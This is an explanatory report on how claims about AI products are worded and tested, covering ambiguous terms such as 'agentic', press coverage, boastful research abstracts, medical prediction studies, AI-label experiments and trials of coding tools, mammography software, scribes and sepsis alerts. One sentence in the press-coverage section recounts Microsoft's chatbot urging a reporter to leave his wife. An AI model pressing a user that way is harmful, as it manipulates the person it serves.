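LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. A company can benefit from the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one if somebody objects. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", and say that people can do it without intending to mislead.

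"Agentic" is one of their examples. In everyday use, an agent acts on its own initiative and may be responsible for the outcome. In the technical sense, an agentic system can be a simple loop in which a model generates text and software reads the text and calls other programs, repeating until it reaches a stopping condition. "Reasoning" also has a modest technical meaning, which is writing out intermediate steps before an answer. The title of the paper by Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method, said that the model was reasoning, although they left that question open.

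"AI-powered" is ambiguous in a similar way to LaCroix and colleagues' main examples. Even when the label is true, the model may perform only a small part of what the product does. Zhu and colleagues note that lawsuits have accused some sellers of using the label falsely.

A seller could turn each word into a testable claim. The table does this for the shop's drafting tool, with invented figures.

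| Launch word | Testable claim it could stand for | What the word leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Agentic" | The tool completes 70% of refund requests without human help | Which requests it handles, how many it gets wrong and who pays for the mistakes |
| "Reasoning" | Writing out steps first raises the share of usable drafts from 90% to 94% | Whether the gain holds for new emails and is worth the extra wait |
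| "AI-powered" | A language model writes every draft, with no stored templates | Whether the drafts are better than templates |

All three are capability claims, so the benefit to the shop would still need its own evidence.

LaCroix and colleagues chose examples that suit their argument and did not measure how readers understand the words, though experiments on AI labels have looked at how buyers respond. LaCroix and colleagues also argue that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for old designs. Whether the design is new matters less to a buyer, because the same loop can do far more with a better model. Their point about ambiguity holds however capable the system is.

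### How newspapers pass on company claims

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how ChatGPT became the centre of a hype wave, drawing on the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI's page for ChatGPT invited users to "Ask me anything", and Meta later used almost the same line. Bareis argues that this presented a text generator as a source of knowledge, although it made up facts just as earlier chatbots had. Bareis also considers the launch premature because the public served as testers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended releasing such systems as a way to gain experience running them in the real world.

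Newspapers sometimes used more dramatic language than the companies. The *New York Times* described the rivalry between technology firms as an "arms race", while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a race sometimes worried him. Bareis concludes that the newspaper promoted the image of a battle more than the executives did. Alarming stories also attracted attention, such as a reporter's account of Microsoft's chatbot urging him to leave his wife.

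Bareis closely reads selected articles but doesn't count how much coverage was credulous. The study also treats very different statements as hype, from Bill Gates's remark in 2023 that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet to researchers' warnings of catastrophe. Strong language can turn out to be justified, and Gates's comparison looks much less extravagant in late 2026 than it did in 2023. Some of Bareis's points about the limits of chatbots fit the first ChatGPT better than current systems.

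For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had three trained coders look for grand promises and talk of disappointment in 208 articles about AI. The articles appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Most contained neither, and disappointment was more common than grand promises. The promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry with a stake in the product.

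Articles that cited people with a stake in the product were more likely to stress mainly its benefits. Of the 52 articles that cited only such people, 71% did so, compared with 46% of the 115 that also cited others and 12% of the 41 that cited nobody with a stake.

These differences don't prove that the choice of sources changed the tone. A reporter writing about a new product will naturally call its maker, and one writing about a biased algorithm will call its critics, so the topic may explain both the sources and the tone. Reporters could also challenge a company's account without quoting a critic. Among articles that cited only interested parties, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still mainly stressed drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

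The two studies' methods are too different to show that newspapers became more credulous after ChatGPT, though together they might suggest it. Vicsek and colleagues counted a benefit the same way whether the article presented it as possible or certain, so their percentages measure how favourable the coverage was, not how exaggerated it was. Someone would have to apply their coding rules to articles from 2023 onwards to find out whether the coverage changed.

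### Bold language in research papers

AI companies also make claims in research papers, as OpenAI did with GDPval. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted 139 promotional words, such as "innovative" and "unique", in the abstracts of 17 million papers published from 2000 to 2024. The words became more common in all 23 fields they examined, and their use increased markedly from 2023. Computer science overtook business as the field that used them most. But the list also includes "significant" and "robust", which have precise meanings in statistics, and some methods really are novel.

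Authors with strong results have good reason to write boldly, and a word count can't separate the results from the style. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to do so by holding the results constant. They took 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For each one, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles ranging from cautious to visionary. Another model compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one with the stronger claims. Qiu and colleagues turned these choices into scores with a formula much like those used to rate chess players:

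P(A is judged bolder than B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the rhetorical strengths of the two abstracts, and an abstract's score is the natural logarithm of its strength. An abstract that scores one point higher than another should therefore win the comparison about 73% of the time. The majority of human judges agreed with the model in 88% of the comparisons they checked.

The conference's reviewers, who read the whole paper, did not give better or worse marks to papers with bolder abstracts. But among papers with equal marks, one extra point of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. This fits the theory that exaggeration works when the audience doesn't check, though authors who write boldly may also promote their work harder in other ways.

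Abstracts became much bolder after 2023, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. In papers from 2024 and 2025, they estimate AI use at 21% in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9% in the least bold tenth. Some of the exaggeration may therefore come from tools that authors used to polish their English.

A more specific fault is drawing conclusions broader than the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 231 papers that evaluate AI and estimated that about half drew conclusions about "AI" in general. In a larger set of papers, the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. These conclusions can understate what AI can do if the researchers tested an old model. People who checked five AI-written papers by hand for *ScientistCrew* (2026) found that the numbers were almost always right, but that some claims covered more methods or settings than the study had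 tested. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes exaggerated claims in machine-learning papers as rarely false outright but often stronger than the evidence.

Of the claims made in research papers, those about social benefit usually go furthest beyond what was tested. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue that researchers at the main machine-learning conferences usually support such claims with benchmark scores alone. Their evidence is examples rather than a count, but a count does exist for one branch of medical AI.

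### An audit of medical prediction studies

In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng (2026) compared claims with evidence in 177 studies of multimodal models that predict a diagnosis, an outcome or a response to treatment. Multimodal models combine at least two sources of data, such as a scan and a blood test. Feng took 81 of the studies from an earlier review and 96 from a random sample of papers indexed between January 2025 and September 2026. Percentages for the recent group are estimates for all the papers Feng sampled from.

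A hospital that wants to use such a model may have to pay for an extra test, so it needs to know how much the extra data add. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The gain depends on which simpler model the researchers compare with. Suppose a model using only the scan scores 0.80, one using only the blood test scores 0.74, and the combined model scores 0.85. The true gain over the best single source is 0.05. If the researchers never build the scan-only model, the gain appears to be 0.11, although the combined model is no better. In general,

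apparent gain = true gain + (best single-source score − second-best score)

Feng examined 78 studies that had built a separate model for every source. Their average gain over the best single-source model was 0.046, and that model beat the second best by an average of 0.062. Leaving it out of the comparison would therefore have more than doubled the average gain, to 0.108.

That is the worst case, and these 78 studies had not left out any models. But studies that lacked at least one of the single-source models reported larger gains, averaging 0.080. The omission need not be deliberate, since researchers often add a new test to an existing model and never build a model from the new test alone. Complete comparisons fell from 69% of the older studies to about 46% of the recent ones, although an extra model takes little work once the researchers have the data.

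None of the 177 studies included a prospective evaluation. In 16 of them, the researchers recruited patients prospectively but did not have the model make predictions as the cases arose. Even so, researchers claimed more than predictive performance in 84% of the older studies and about 88% of the recent ones.

Most of these claims were cautious. Feng recorded the strongest claim in each abstract or conclusion, and counted a statement that a model "may" support doctors' decisions as going beyond performance. Such milder claims, some of which may be reasonable forecasts, appeared in 80% of the older studies and about 74% of the recent ones. Claims that a model would improve care or patients' outcomes, which are harder to defend without a prospective test, rose from 4% of the older studies to about 14% of the recent ones. This increase was no longer statistically significant when Feng added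 studies from a second database.

Authors with little evidence made claims beyond performance about as often as everyone else. Each additional type of evidence went with 17% higher odds of such a claim, but the margin of error ran from 20% lower to 70% higher, so there may be no link. The strongest claims were more common in studies with a decision-curve analysis, which uses past data to estimate whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm. Authors claimed improved care in about 32% of studies with this analysis and 7% of those without it. This extra evidence did not show what happens to patients when doctors use the model.

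Judging the strength of a claim is partly subjective. A second reviewer who recoded 36 of the studies agreed with Feng on 86% of the claims, compared with 94% on whether the comparison was complete. The selection of studies may also have made prospective testing look rarer than it is, because Feng included only papers that compared a combined model with a simpler one. Researchers running a trial of a finished tool would have little reason to make that comparison.

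Feng suggests that journals ask authors who claim clinical usefulness to state the level of evidence they reached, and that journals allow claims of improved care only in studies that measured care or outcomes.

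## Controlled experiments: what an AI label does and whether products help

Companies put "AI" in their adverts because they expect it to change what buyers think. Researchers can test this by giving people the same product with and without the label. They can also run randomised trials to see whether a product that actually uses AI helps its users.

### What an AI label changes

Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" only have a button that opens a chatbot. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of such a label in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. They gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and described it in three ways. In one round, they presented it as a plain mouse. In another, a message said that AI would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the other, participants rested a hand on a fake sensor and read that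 AI would adjust the mouse to signals such as their heart rate. The mouse and its settings stayed the same throughout, and the order of the rounds was random. The researchers also staged a small connection error to make the AI more believable, and no participant suspected the deception.

In each round, participants clicked 225 times on targets of different widths and distances. This is a standard test for pointing devices, based on Fitts' law, which relates the time a movement takes to its difficulty:

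difficulty (in bits) = log₂(2 × distance / width)

The throughput score is difficulty divided by time. It combines speed and accuracy once the target width is adjusted for where the clicks land.

| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" mouse | "Biosensor AI" mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, before use (1–7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
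| Workload, after use (0–100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability, after use (0–100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

The label raised expectations by about two points on a seven-point scale, but participants were no faster or more accurate and did not find the work easier. The biosensor mouse's lower usability score may be due to chance, since the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another that was better suited to the data. With only 28 people, the team could easily have missed small effects. The question about expectations also asked participants to compare the mice, which may have encouraged them to name a favourite.

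In interviews, participants still described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, although it had no AI. A seller could have used their comments as testimonials.

Earlier experiments with fake AI found more of an effect. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another solved word puzzles, some believing that an AI was adapting the task to help them. They expected to do better, and still thought so afterwards. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but people who are good at puzzles probably expect to do well anyway. According to von Felten and colleagues, the fake support itself made no difference to performance. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports a stronger effect. People with a fake AI responded faster and performed better, even when the researchers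 had told them to expect a poor system.

Von Felten and colleagues conclude that effects on performance are fragile and depend on the setting. They suggest that their participants' ratings did not improve because everyone knows how a mouse feels to use. Belief might influence performance more with an unfamiliar product.

Drug researchers deal with this problem by giving the comparison group a dummy pill. The same method works for a computer mouse, but users would notice if a fake email assistant drafted no emails. In most trials of generative AI, users know whether they have the product, so measured results are safer evidence than users' opinions.

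### When a false claim about AI comes out

Whether overclaiming benefits a company depends partly on what happens when customers find out. In the *AI-washing* experiment, 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a fictional company that said it either did or did not use AI. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later, the insurer paid less than they had hoped, and they learned whether it had used AI to calculate the payment. They then rated the company from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

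| What the insurer said | It had used AI | It had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| "We use AI" | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (false boast) |
| "We do not use AI" | 2.12 (hidden use) | 3.39 (honest) |

In their experiment, Greg Nyilasy and Harsha Gangadharbatla compared honest and lying companies that had made the same claim about whether they used AI. Among those that denied using AI, the company that lied scored 1.27 points below the honest one. Among those that said they used AI, the two scored about the same. Participants' willingness to renew the policy followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that consumers mind hidden AI use much more than false claims to use it, perhaps because they have come to expect companies to boast.

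Once the truth was out, falsely claiming to use AI lowered an insurer's score more than hiding its use of AI. An insurer without AI scored 3.39 if it admitted this and 2.44 if it claimed to use AI, a loss of 0.95. An insurer with AI scored 2.49 if it admitted this and 2.12 if it hid it, a loss of 0.37. These differences reflect a company's incentives because it knows whether it uses AI and chooses only what to say. False boasters look lightly treated in the original comparison because participants also disliked the insurer that was honest about using AI.

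In the original comparison, a company caught falsely claiming to use AI did no worse than a rival that had really built it. A company whose competitors all use AI may therefore feel that it has little to lose by pretending to use it too.

The experiment measured intentions rather than purchases, and the imaginary customers had just received a disappointing payment. People who buy a product because of its AI might react more angrily to a false claim about it. Participants always learned the truth, whereas real customers may never find out what software their insurer uses.

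### METR's first trial with software developers

Software developers were among the first professionals to use generative AI heavily, and researchers have run several trials with them. The best-known is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that AI slowed the developers down.

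METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

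METR measured the effect as

average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. The result was +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. A simple comparison of average times gives +34%, but by the developers' own predictions the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

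The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they expected to need 91 minutes with it and afterwards thought they had needed 96, but the measured effect implies 143 minutes. Outside experts were further off. METR offered 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts payment for accurate predictions, and on average they expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

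Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they also spent time writing instructions. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. As in the example of the shop's drafting tool, using and checking the AI cancelled out the time it saved.

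Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. They found evidence against six others, including that developers had cheated or had used outdated models. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. One of these was that some developers found AI less tiring and may have accepted slower work in return.

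Earlier trials had found large time savings on tasks that the researchers chose. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), 95 freelance programmers wrote a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took about 56% less time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google estimated that AI features cut the time for a more complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Models have usually seen many basic web servers in training, and programmers who are new to a task can't draw on years of experience with it. These results can all be correct for the people and tasks involved.

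METR's trial was small and relied on developers' own records of their time, although Becker and colleagues checked many against the recordings. They warned that their result did not apply to all programming and that better models might soon reverse it. Later progress does not change their finding that experienced professionals used a product for many hours and still misjudged the direction of its effect.

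### The follow-up trial and its missing developers

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but six months later it announced that the method no longer worked, mainly because many developers now refused to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, but it may also have saved a useful amount of time. Some people announced online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) pointed out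 in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not said this.

METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates. People who expected the most from AI were less willing to join, because the study would randomly bar them from using it on half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to join. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

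In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the time for the others, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five faster tasks from the trial, the total for the remaining six falls from 12 hours to 11, and the measured saving is only about 8%.

METR's explanation depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up, although its first trial showed that they can be badly wrong. A reanalysis of the new data partly supports the assumption. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the data were missing and that the missing tasks and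 developers resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large effect and gave no margins of error, so the 20% only illustrates how much selection could have lowered the original estimate.

Developers also had trouble recording their time, because many worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

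METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a model-training program and randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence of fast progress, at least on that task. But like OpenAI's claim about Basis, it compares two models, so a buyer still would not know how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

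### A benefit shown in breast screening

A large Swedish trial did show that an AI product helped. Two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray in Sweden. In the trial, AI software decided whether each X-ray needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers.

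Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which summarises these results, also reports no significant increase in false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due or within two years of a woman's final screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and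 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had set out to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The whole interval lay below that limit, so the AI system passed.

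The trial was far too small to confirm a fall of this size. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, an 80% chance of confirming it would require about 590,000 women in each group, and the Swedish groups had about 53,000 each. The evidence supports a seller's claim that the system finds more cancers with less reading and no more false alarms, but not a claim that it reduces interval cancers or saves lives. Hall (2026) opened *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* with a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, a figure based on counts of 75 and 89 that Gommers and colleagues presented only as a description.

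Other trials support AI in breast screening, though they tested different things. In one, a radiologist working with AI found no fewer cancers than two radiologists. In a Korean study, radiologists working alone found 13.8% more cancers when they used AI.

### AI note-taking for doctors

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Thousands of American healthcare facilities were already using them when the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes the results as the first rigorous evidence for the technology. The makers may have run unpublished tests, but hospitals were buying the scribes before any randomised trial of them had been published.

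*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla's product, or work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

| Compared with doctors working as usual | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which doctors used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time spent on notes | −1.7% | −9.5% |
| Confidence interval | −9.4% to +5.9% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
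| Change in task load (scale of 0–400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |

Only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time. That doesn't prove it is the better product, because the two intervals overlap widely. Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, and those without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds over the same period, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes. The average includes the many visits in which doctors did not use the scribe. If the whole saving came from visits in which they did, it would be nearly 80 seconds for each of those visits.

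Nabla announced the result under the headline *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025). Nabla could support that claim, but the headline does not give the size of the gain.

Doctors with either scribe reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, even though DAX saved no measurable time. Correcting a note may have been less tiring than writing one while talking to a patient. But the doctors knew they had a new AI tool, and the experiments with fake AI suggest that some of the relief could have come from expecting it to help. Doctors also said that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, so they still had to check the notes.

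A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger time saving with a scribe from another company, Abridge. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 doctors and other clinicians received the scribe in three waves, in random order. With it, they spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day, and a typical clinician used it for 71% of notes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* also describes a meaningful reduction in burnout. Work outside normal hours fell too, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme values.

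After the trial, the hospital system offered the scribe more widely. It reports that the number of clinicians with a human remote scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, cutting costs by $4.4 million. The trial did not test this, but the saving shows that an organisation may gain most from a part of its budget that has little to do with how fast doctors type.

The size of the time saving remains uncertain even after these two trials. The 2026 review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* calls them the best available evidence on workload and burnout, but rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty.

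### What trials miss

A trial tests one version of a product, and the seller may have replaced that version by the time the results arrive. The Swedish researchers tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara on women who joined in 2021 and 2022, and published their main result in 2026. A product can even change during a trial. Afshar and Baumann warn that the scribe in week 15 may not work as it did in week 2, because the vendor can update it without notice. They monitored for sudden changes in how clinicians used the scribe and wrote notes. This monitoring could reveal an update but not remove its effect on the results.

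A trial's results also depend on who agrees to take part. METR's study lost people who would not work without AI, so it probably underestimated the benefit. The Wisconsin trial admitted only clinicians willing to use the scribe, so its results may overstate the benefit for a hospital that gives one to every clinician. A buyer should ask whether the participants resembled the people who will use the product.

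The choice of tasks matters just as much, as the trials with programmers show. Workers with AI may also take on new work, such as small projects that weren't worth the effort before. A trial that compares times for a fixed list of tasks will miss the value of that work, as well as any bottlenecks elsewhere. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output, partly because colleagues had more AI-written code to review.

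### Should companies wait for trials?

If a product changes every few months, a trial's result could be out of date by the time a journal publishes it. That is a good reason not to wait for publication, but a much weaker reason not to run the trial. The experiment with GitHub Copilot took five weeks and ended just before the product's general release in June 2022, although the paper did not appear until the following February. Alibaba's trial of its reply assistant took four weeks. If a company releases a new version every three months, a five-week trial leaves about eight weeks to use the result.

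Large benefits are also cheap to test. If tasks are assigned by chance, a common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is

tasks in each group = 16 × (spread of task times / time saved)²

with both quantities as a share of the average task time. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. The figures below assume a spread of 50%.

| Advertised time saving | Tasks needed in each group |
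|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 30% | 45 |
| 10% | 400 |
| 5% | 1,600 |

The shop's 50 agents answer 3,000 emails a day. At that volume, the shop could test a claimed saving of 30% in under an hour and a saving of 5% in just over a day. A real trial should last longer, since agents need time to learn the tool and emails vary from week to week. Even so, a company that advertises a large saving can't reasonably say that measuring it would take too long.

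Testing does not have to delay the launch. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that Wisconsin had bought its scribe licences for clinical use whether or not the trial went ahead. It could not train everyone at once, so the researchers chose at random who went first. A software company could stagger the release of a low-risk product in the same way.

Old results are still of some use if the claim includes the version, the users and the comparison. "Version 3 saved support agents 8% of their time in a trial last spring" stays true after version 4 comes out, and buyers can judge how much has changed. If updates mostly improve a product, an old positive result may understate the new version's benefit, and an old negative result may no longer apply. METR found a slowdown with early-2025 tools, and nobody should use that result as an estimate for late-2026 tools.

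Short trials can measure frequent outcomes such as minutes spent per email, but a rare and serious harm may not appear until hundreds of thousands of people have used a product. In medicine, waiting can also harm patients. If the Swedish detection rates hold elsewhere, screening a million women with AI would find about 1,400 more cancers than screening them without it. But nobody knew this in 2021, and the software could have missed more cancers than two radiologists.

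The Swedish researchers dealt with this by publishing in stages. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the researchers reported only that detection had not declined. They reported a higher detection rate once the full results supported it.

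## Observation of deployed systems: what usage and outcome records show

Many AI products go on sale without a randomised trial, but their use leaves records such as alert logs, time stamps, pay data and recall notices. These records can cover millions of uses in ordinary conditions. Their main weakness is the lack of random assignment.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 patient stays at their own hospital.

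Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician ordered tests or treatment. A model can do well on such a test by recognising what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

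Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic therefore had evidence for its figure, but hospitals needed to know whether the model would warn them about patients they might otherwise miss. For every 100 stays with sepsis, the model flagged 33 and missed 67. It also flagged about 240 stays without sepsis. Only seven of the 33 sepsis stays it flagged involved a patient who had not received timely antibiotics.

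In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly similar to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84.

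| Per 100 hospital stays with sepsis | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, Oregon, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 33 | 60 | 60 |
| Septic patients missed | 67 | 40 | 40 |
| Other patients flagged | 240 | about 400 | about 170 |

The two tests used different definitions of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so the new version would catch 60% of cases. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. This removed 30% of cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all septic patients there.

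False alarms remain common because sepsis is rare. Of every 100 patients in the Michigan analysis, about four had sepsis. Flagging 60% of those four gives two or three correct alerts, while wrongly flagging 17% of the other 96 gives about 16 false ones.

Measured accuracy also depends on how predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran an untuned copy of version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. When they judged each septic patient by the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and everyone else by the highest score of the stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.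 The first method, which is the usual one, leaves out false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay that nurses have to deal with.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1. Epic's accuracy claim for the new version has held up well in outside tests. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives, the benefit that matters most to patients.

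### Millions of AI-drafted notes

The Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California, began offering them an AI scribe in October 2023. *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* (Robeznieks) reported after a ten-week pilot that most users saved an average of one hour a day.

The pilot's figures are hard to reconcile with that. The 3,442 doctors used the scribe 303,266 times, which is fewer than two uses per doctor per working day, and a note normally took about five minutes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) gives the pilot's measured change, taken from Tierney and colleagues' 2024 report. Users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7. The fall was 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, larger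 for users.

Tierney and colleagues' 2025 follow-up covers 7,260 doctors and 2,576,627 visits over 63 weeks. *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (Feldheim, 2025) reports their estimate that users saved 15,791 hours compared with non-users. That is about 22 seconds per visit, or just over two hours per doctor over the whole period. The published conversion to 1,794 working days appears to contain swapped digits, since 15,791 hours make 1,974 eight-hour days. The totals also do not support the savings of about 20 minutes a day that Estiri's commentary for the National Academy of Medicine attributes to the same research.

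The time figures come from the electronic record system, so they don't depend on doctors' memories. But the doctors chose whether to use the scribe. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that adopters had previously spent longer on notes and seen fewer patients a day. Doctors who spend unusually long on notes often move back towards the average anyway, which would look like time saved by the scribe.

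The heaviest third of users accounted for 89% of the uses and saved two and a half times as much time per note as the others. Tierney and colleagues call this a "dose–response" and want to encourage wider use. But doctors may use the AI scribe more because it suits them, in which case persuading the rest to use it more would save less time than the heavy users' results suggest. There is still some evidence of a real effect, because heavy users went from spending more time on notes than their colleagues to spending less, which a drift towards the average would not explain.

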